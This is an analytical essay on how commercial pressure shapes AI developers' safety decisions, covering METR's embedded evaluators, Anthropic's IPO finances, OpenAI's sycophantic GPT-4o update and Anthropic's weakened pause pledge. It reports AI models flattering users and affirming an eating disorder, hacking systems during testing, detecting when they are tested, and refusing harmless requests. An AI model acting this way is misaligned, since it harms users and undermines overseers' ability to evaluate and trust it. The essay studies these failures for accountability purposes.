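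The six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological and chemical weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

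These terms are better than outsiders might have expected, because Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. But the companies still choose their evaluators, and six people can examine only a small part of a company with thousands of employees.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, and said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This makes it much less dependent on the companies it evaluates than an auditor is on a client that pays it. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that developers have given METR access and free use of their models, which it also uses in its own research. An evaluator that needs a company's cooperation for its next report has some reason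 to be careful about what it says in the current one. Its staff may also come to sympathise with the company employees they work with.

METR published a detailed study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the study was separate from the embedded team arrangement and had begun well before it. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and included the company in a pilot study of four developers in early 2026.

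The November study drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports that staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures measure different things, but anyone relying only on the staff's impressions could have greatly overestimated how much overall progress had sped up.

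According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study that Anthropic had probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework. Outside evaluators should be able to give this sort of warning. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to the framework.

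The study was less open than the pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November, METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help rivals go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, so readers have to rely on METR to object if the company redacts too much.

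None of this work was about incentives. METR's embedded team has the access of a risk assessment team, which presumably can't see colleagues' bonuses, shareholdings or promotion records. The evaluators might therefore learn that someone waived a failed test, but not what that person gained from the launch. METR could ask about pay, though, since Reuters doesn't list it among the off-limits subjects and METR may publish findings about Anthropic's practices. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Private interviews, which METR has asked all developers to allow, are probably the best way to learn about undocumented pressure.

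Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. Wells Fargo had such examiners, and by January 2010 they knew of 700 whistleblower complaints about gaming of the bank's incentive plans, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's own review of the scandal. When they asked Tolstedt about the number, she said it was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints. The examiners didn't investigate further, although they had legal powers that METR lacks.

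## Where commercial pressure enters an AI developer

An evaluator working inside an AI developer will ask better questions about pressure if she knows where the company's money comes from and what it owes. Outsiders mostly had to guess at this until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November.

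These figures vary in reliability. American securities rules require a company to have its annual accounts audited before it lists, but not its accounts for part of a year. Anthropic's 2025 figures should therefore have passed an audit, while its 2026 figures are the company's own, although investors can sue over serious misstatements. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, so outsiders rely on its executives' remarks and leaks.

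Money can distort a developer's decisions through at least six channels. The entries in this table are inferences from how each channel works, and a particular company's arrangements could change them.

| Channel | Who feels it most | How soon | Commitment most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Founders and staff | Within minutes of bad news | Being open about dangers |
| Usage billing | Product and sales teams | The same day | Blocking misuse |
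| Large customers | Sales staff and senior executives | Within days of a complaint | Applying safeguards to everyone |
| Advertising and engagement | Consumer product teams | Within days of changing a feature | Protecting users' privacy and wellbeing |
| Compute contracts | The chief executive and finance staff | Every month, for years | Pausing when a model looks dangerous |
| Rivals' releases | Researchers and safety testers | Within days of a rival's launch | Finishing tests before release |

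### Shares

Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company sold 956 million shares and its seven founders sold more than 23 million of their own. These sales and a private sale to companies including Google and Nvidia raised more than $107 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

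Anthropic's founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They also control just over half the votes, so outside shareholders can't force them to release a model early. But the founders would still lose money if those shareholders sold.

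Employees' incentives also depend on when they can sell their shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, until about mid-May 2027, and the founders up to a year. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. If the company discovered a safety problem in April 2027, an employee planning to sell in May would have a strong financial reason to want the announcement delayed until after the sale.

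Owning shares also gives people a reason to be careful. A disaster that ruined the company would destroy most of the founders' wealth, and someone who can't sell for a year has to worry about what might go wrong in that year. Shareholders have less financial reason to worry about harm that would appear after they had sold or would never affect the share price.

OpenAI's staff own equity too, but the company has not listed. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026 and said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Los Angeles Times, *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future*, 2026). Sam Altman called going public in 2026 "ill-advised". In November the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

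A private company has no daily share price, so the commercial pressure on it probably peaks when it raises money. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) repeats a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that OpenAI was hurrying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic listed.

### Revenue billed by usage

Anthropic charges most customers according to how much they use its Claude models. Digiday's *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that usage fees brought in $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or about 80%. Subscriptions made up the rest. Third-quarter revenue alone was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

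When a safeguard blocks a request, the developer usually loses the fee. If a filter for dangerous requests wrongly stopped one in every 100 legitimate ones, and customers didn't try again, a developer with Anthropic's usage fees would lose roughly $130 million in six months. Loosening the filter so that it wrongly stopped only one in 1,000 would recover about $120 million of that.

The product team could measure this gain within days. It might never find out how many dangerous requests the looser filter let through, because people don't complain about getting help they should have been refused. Kerr's insurer likewise didn't get complaints from the customers it overpaid.

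Usage billing can also reward work that customers don't need. A developer that charges by the amount of text earns more from a long answer than from a short one that is just as good. Customers can limit this by watching their bills. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that companies have begun to cut back on AI as fees rise.

Some revenue comes from uses the developer is trying to stop. Other companies pay Anthropic for Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has been working to limit this, and succeeding will reduce its sales in the short run. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that the amended prospectus gives no further detail on how much revenue is involved. Anyone reviewing the company's incentives should ask for that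 figure.

OpenAI now faces similar pressures from business customers. Brockman said in November that these customers provided most of its revenue, up from 30% in earlier periods (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). In March the company said it was making $2 billion a month. By October, according to an unnamed Reuters source, it was telling investors that its revenue had reached $50 billion a year, or about $4.2 billion a month. Neither figure shows how much of the revenue is billed by usage.

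### Large customers

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue from January to September 2026, and none provided more than 10%, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Anthropic was less dependent on its biggest customers than in 2025, when two provided 12% each. But the five still spent an average of about $550 million each per quarter. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, so losing one of them without cutting costs could have roughly doubled the loss.

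Many of Anthropic's customers can stop spending at any time, so a complaint from one of the largest is likely to reach a senior executive quickly. That customer may be asking for an exemption from a safeguard. For example, a developer can detect misuse by searching records of how customers use its models, but a customer with confidential documents may want it to keep no records. Exempting five customers could remove the safeguard from a quarter of the developer's business.

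Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, lists data retention on one model, Claude Fable, among the reasons Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter. He also mentions several models that users disliked and a strong rival from OpenAI, so it is hard to tell how much data retention mattered.

Amazon and Google have more influence over Anthropic than ordinary customers do. They invest in the company, supply its computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). About 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September came through cloud providers. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing power.

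Resellers can also make it harder to block misuse, because a developer may rely on them to turn away suspicious customers, and they earn a fee by accepting those customers. Anthropic says its identity checks vary with how customers get access to Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Reuters calculates that cloud platforms kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales in 2025.

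### Advertising and engagement

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, while Anthropic has promised to keep them out of Claude. *OpenAI Wants To Go Public* (Outlook Business, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI expected $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Advertising revenue would have to multiply by about two and a half every year for four years to reach that target.

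ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in mid-2026, so $100 billion a year would be about $111 per user. OpenAI could add users, charge advertisers more, show more advertisements or keep people in the app for longer. The last is the most worrying, because a chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking until three in the morning may increase advertising revenue while harming them. A product team can measure extra time in the app within days, but damage to someone's mental health may take months to appear and be hard to trace to the product.

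This forecast may be too high, since companies have good reason to show investors optimistic numbers. It also dates from the spring, before Brockman described how quickly the business side had grown. If that growth continues, OpenAI may need less advertising revenue than it expected.

A developer without advertisements still benefits when people use its product habitually. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because they encourage their employers to buy Claude. Anthropic also admits that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood". Still, it has less reason than an advertising business to prolong conversations, because users are probably more likely to recommend Claude to their employers if they finish their work early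 than if they stay up all night talking to it.

### Compute contracts

AI developers often have to book computing power years before they know how much customers will use. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, it would take in $67.8 billion in a year, slightly less than the amount due. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that the total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under agreements without fixed amounts.

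Anthropic is in no immediate danger of running out of money. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover nearly two years of such payments even before the share sale. The contracts put more pressure on its plans for later years. An agreement with Amazon, for example, commits it to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036.

Fixed contracts also make it more expensive to delay a release. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Suppose a developer with the same costs would lose $1 billion in revenue from a month's delay. If it could stop paying for the compute it no longer needed, the delay would cost it $450 million. If it had to pay anyway, the delay would cost the full $1 billion. The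 real difference would be smaller, because the developer could use the spare computers for research or safety tests.

Some contracts are more flexible. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary could cost up to $120.5 billion by 2029, including about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic can cancel one SpaceX deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice. If the same terms covered all the SpaceX capacity, Anthropic would pay about $9 billion during the notice period.

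Short-term compute contracts give a developer more freedom but cost more. Anthropic said that $5 billion of compute capacity bought on short-term commitments was a primary driver of its third-quarter operating loss. A developer that wants to be able to pause later may therefore have to pay more for compute now, and its board could reasonably count the extra cost as safety spending.

Safety researchers also have to compete for the compute they need for experiments. The teams serving customers and training the next model need it too, and their work is easier to connect to revenue. Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. One week is too short to show a trend, and nobody knows the ideal share. But if the share fell over several quarters,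 that would be a reason to ask who had decided on it.

OpenAI's plans depend more on outside money. In June, The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* (2026) reported that OpenAI projected spending around $122 billion on compute for research alone by 2028. The company expected to use up $85 billion in cash that year, even if its sales doubled from the year before. Faster growth since then may have improved the outlook, but a company with such plans has to keep investors confident for years.

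### Rivals' release dates

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Skipping a release could greatly slow Anthropic's growth, though it would not lose 80% of its revenue, because many customers would keep using the older model. Its revenue growth fell from about 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to its models being weaker relative to its rivals'.

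A rival's launch can therefore suddenly make a comfortable testing schedule expensive. The developer can respond by shortening its own tests or interpreting an unclear result generously. Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. The students Babcock studied and the auditors Moore studied tended to make that kind of ambiguous judgement in their own side's favour.

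Anthropic warns investors that being careful could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept fewer limits. It also says it can't assure them that it will achieve its "Company Purpose" of developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* cites another warning that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

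The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are weak evidence of what its leaders intend to do, because lawyers fill prospectuses with everything that might go wrong. Mowshowitz still concludes from the full document that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But Anthropic also discloses in the prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, so competition doesn't determine all of its decisions.

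### When another business pays for AI

Google and Meta can fund AI from their advertising profits, whereas Anthropic gets almost all of its revenue from AI. Google and Meta could survive one disappointing model or the loss of a few large AI customers, which should make it easier for them to delay a release. But advertising can pay for only so much, and Yeni Safak reports that both companies were seeking new funding for data centres in the autumn of 2026.

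AI teams at Google and Meta face pressure to protect the companies' older advertising businesses. Google could lose search advertising if people ask a rival's chatbot instead of searching the web, so its executives might rush out a model even if the model itself earns almost nothing. Meta's managers may value an AI assistant because it keeps people on the company's social networks longer. An incentive review at either company would need to look at advertising targets as well as the AI team's targets.

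Advertising also gives a company a reason to collect personal data. According to the Los Angeles Times, Google's founders went public with the motto "Don't be evil". Seven years later the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, charged the company with deceptively breaching consumers' privacy. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million, then a record penalty, in a case about the privacy of people using Apple's Safari browser. It settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing. The cases show that a well-known motto does little to protect users, though they don't prove that advertising caused the conduct.

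### Whether safety sells

Commercial pressure can also make a developer safer. A bank that lets an AI model work in its systems wants one that won't leak data, invent figures or take actions it wasn't asked to take. Anthropic says it earns more from businesses than from consumers, and warns investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances. Nate Elliott, an analyst at eMarketer, told Digiday that Anthropic is right to put its image first while customers can easily switch between chatbots.

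Anthropic's growth is consistent with this argument. By September 2026, its existing business customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. They value the product, but the figure doesn't measure how much they value its safety, and many may just want the most capable model.

The argument is strongest when the customer suffers the harm, notices it soon and can leave. If a model deletes a customer's files, the customer will probably know within hours and may move to a rival. Customers' freedom to leave lets them press a developer to weaken a safeguard, but it also lets them punish the developer for an unreliable product. But leaving may be harder than their contracts suggest. A survey of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, cited by ITPro, found that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the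 next day.

Customers have much less reason to punish harm to other people. Suppose a safeguard against hacking would cost a developer $10 million a year in lost sales and prevent $100 million of expected damage to outsiders. If the developer would bear only $3 million of that damage through lawsuits and bad publicity, the safeguard would leave it $7 million worse off, even though everyone together would be $90 million better off. Anthropic says that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets. The targets didn't have to be Anthropic customers, and victims who aren't customers can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

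Customers also have little influence over harm that arises before release. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that AI models hacked companies and broke into government websites during testing that year. Customers can't refuse to buy a model that isn't on sale yet, and the finished model might be extremely reliable for them even if the company endangered other people while building it.

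When one AI developer damages its reputation, others share some of the damage. Anthropic warns that the public may judge it together with other AI companies "regardless of differences in our approach or conduct". If it does, a careless rival's accident hurts a careful developer's reputation, and the careful developer gets only part of the credit for avoiding accidents itself. This weakens the commercial reward for being careful, though it gives careful developers a reason to support rules that bind everyone.

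Even customers willing to pay more for a model that would never help cause a catastrophe have no good way to tell which developer sells one. A company can test whether a model handles its invoices correctly, but it can't readily test whether the same model would help someone build a weapon. Developers struggle with such tests too. Anthropic says that models may detect when they are being tested, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

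## What AI developers have done under commercial pressure

An AI developer's finances can show where commercial pressure might come from, but judging whether it gave in requires looking at its decisions. A developer may loosen a standard because people inside the company gain from the change, because a rival's behaviour makes the old standard too hard to keep, or because the developer has sincerely changed its mind.

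These explanations overlap, since a careless rival matters partly because it threatens sales, but different evidence would support each one. If an internal incentive was responsible, the developer would probably have loosened the standard even without a rival, and the people who gained most would have pushed hardest for the change. If the developer was reacting to a rival, it should tighten the standard again once the rival becomes more careful. If it honestly changed its mind, its reasons should date from before the standard became inconvenient.

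### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

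OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which came out a week later, explains what went wrong. During this stage of training, OpenAI gives a model prompts, scores its answers, and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made other changes, such as how the model used its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

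In an invented example, a frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 7 and 9. Training on the primary signal alone favours the frank answer. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank answer scores 7.1 and the flattering one 7.6, so training favours the flattering answer. This happens whenever user ratings make up more than 20% of the total, even if the people choosing the weights don't want a flattering model.

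OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in them.

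Experienced OpenAI staff who tried the model by hand were less happy. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against a vague unease, a choice similar to the one NASA's managers faced the night before the Challenger launch. It released the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

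OpenAI quickly withdrew the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement about the update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The mistake could have affected many people, since OpenAI said 500 million used ChatGPT each week.

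The New York Times reported in November 2025 that, according to OpenAI employees, people in the trial had been more likely to return to the new version each day, and the company had given such measures more weight than the testers' doubts. OpenAI's own account mentions usage only as one of the things its trials measure. The newspaper also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT had told staff they faced the greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

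Several families have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents allege that OpenAI cut short the safety testing of the original GPT-4o in May 2024 to launch before Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Raine died two weeks before the April update, so it can't have contributed. If the allegations are true, GPT-4o was already dangerously agreeable before OpenAI added the new signal, and restoring an earlier version didn't solve the whole problem.

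A rival's behaviour is the least likely explanation for the April release. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, which would be an odd way to respond to a competitor. The lawsuit's claim about Google concerns a launch a year earlier.

An honest mistake and an internal incentive are both plausible explanations, and they may be hard to separate, because people who want a product to grow can sincerely decide that users know best. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and described its errors in detail, as one would expect if its staff had believed the update was good. But if the Times is right, the company had a growth measure in favour of release and only an impression against it.

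To learn more, an outsider would need the launch criteria OpenAI wrote before the trial, the messages in which managers decided to release the update, and the targets the company used to judge those managers. None of these documents is public, though the lawsuits may make some of them public. OpenAI has promised to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. A record of the updates it has held back for this reason would be the best evidence that its priorities have changed.

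### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The original version "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models became too capable for its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

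Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic's promise to pause had always had an exception. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

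On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

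Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in some circumstances. It currently defines these as models that can compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control and Anthropic can't yet make an equally strong one. It no longer promises to delay when it is in a close race with even one careless rival, which is when it would lose the most by waiting.

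In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that includes its reasons for going ahead with a model despite the risks. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the main reason for dropping the pledge in an interview with Time. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models, and that it didn't make sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic adds in its policy that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it acknowledges that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do.

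Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a long post. He argued, in Williams and Freund's summary, that Anthropic's existing protections had taken great effort to build, that the highest levels of security aren't currently possible, and that adequate regulation looks unlikely. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial interest in the company. This is a good reason to look for support from people with less at stake, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

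### The incentive inside the old policy

Anthropic also argued that the old policy had created a perverse incentive. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because it would then have to pay for expensive safeguards or even pause.

This was a real danger because the evidence had become hard to interpret. Earlier in February, Anthropic had reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so well on most of the company's automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the next threshold. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

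A company can remove this kind of incentive by giving the judgement to someone who won't lose out from an honest answer, or by ensuring that nobody does. Anthropic mostly did the second. It requires an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has made significant redactions, and Anthropic also decides whether a model is highly capable. The new policy therefore makes it easier for the company both to be honest about danger and to go ahead anyway.

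The change also weakened the policy as a precommitment, a way of binding oneself now so that later temptation can't change the decision. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member contrasting the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek story, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them, and this works only if he can't untie himself.

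Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk, whether or not that was true. They also value the Risk Reports, partly because the reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

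They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting the risks in a report would cause much less alarm than breaking a promise. They also worry that other developers may copy the weaker commitments without the extra reports. They think that if Anthropic can't act alone, it should push harder for rules that bind everyone.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

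The case for the rival explanation is fairly good. Anthropic had allowed for careless competitors since 2023, well before the promise threatened its business. It also still promises to delay if competitors with similar models are careful. But all of those competitors must be careful, and Anthropic judges whether they are, so it may never have to delay.

The timing suggests that money could have mattered too. Anthropic rewrote the policy just as its tests were becoming unable to show that its models were below the next threshold. It had raised $30 billion that month from investors, whom a long pause would have disappointed. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped both that threshold and that requirement.

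Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve every release above a certain level of capability. A company worried only about falling behind could have accepted these relatively undemanding steps, so their absence suggests that Anthropic also wanted more freedom for itself. It did adopt a narrower version of the second idea. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on comparisons with other developers.

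The evidence that Anthropic's leaders honestly changed their minds is mostly their own statements. Their argument is coherent, and Williams and Freund largely accept it. But leaders protecting revenue would probably have made the same argument, and might have believed it. Dated drafts of the policy, records of the board's discussions and any estimate of what a pause would cost would help settle the question, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

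Pressure from the American government seems unlikely to explain the rewrite. In the same week, NDTV reports, the defence secretary gave Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its models or lose its government contract. But the Pentagon was objecting to restrictions on military use, not to the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also shows that the company had set at least one of the new Roadmap's goals by 19 February, the week before.

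That goal provides some evidence of how Anthropic treats its new promises. The goal was to build a system that could find ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic says it achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic judged for itself whether it had succeeded, and the goal didn't require it to delay a product.

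### Promises that depend on rivals

Ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI had made its own promises depend on competitors' actions. In April 2025, shortly before the flattering update, it revised its safety framework to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

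These conditions make the clause easier to monitor than Anthropic's old footnote. If OpenAI keeps its word, outsiders will know when it has used the clause and which rival it blames. They could then check whether the rival's system was as dangerous as OpenAI claimed, and whether OpenAI restored its safeguards if the rival improved. Outsiders can't tell from the clause whether OpenAI wrote it out of concern about rivals or to keep its options open. If every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful developer would still set the standard, and the others would be slightly above it.

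By the summer of 2026, more companies had loosened their commitments in this way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The reviewers said these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds.

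The grades are reviewers' opinions, and several of the reviewers share the concerns of the institute, which has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, complained that the method penalises companies that let others download and modify their models. The finding about pauses is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a published policy.

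Four companies loosened similar promises. Each may have been reacting to the others, but all four also had money to lose from a pause and might have loosened their promises anyway. The order of the changes in their published policies is consistent with companies copying one another, though only internal discussions could show whether they did.

### Fewer refusals

Developers also loosen safeguards in ordinary product updates. In late 2023, users mocked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for refusing harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a computer program. When Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said they were much less likely to refuse requests unnecessarily. In September 2025, it said its filters for content about the most dangerous weapons were flagging harmless content a tenth as often as when it first described them.

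Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to make these changes, but they may also have been real improvements. Suppose a filter blocks 90 of 100 dangerous requests and wrongly stops 100 of 10,000 harmless ones. A better filter and a looser one might both reduce the harmless requests stopped to ten, but the better filter would still block 90 dangerous requests while the looser one might block only 60. Customers who complained about refusals would be equally pleased with either.

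The number of dangerous requests that each version lets through would therefore show whether Anthropic improved its safeguards or just weakened them. Some of this evidence is public, because Anthropic reports tests of both kinds of error when it releases a model. But the tests change over time, which makes it hard to compare models released two years apart.

### People who left

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that.

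Leike's complaint is mainly evidence of an internal incentive, since his team's work competed with products for the same computers. OpenAI was also racing Google at the time, and its leaders may have sincerely thought that the team's research was less useful than they had hoped. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so he soon had an interest in how people compared the two companies. OpenAI's records of who requested and received computing power, and why, would show how far he was right, but they aren't public.

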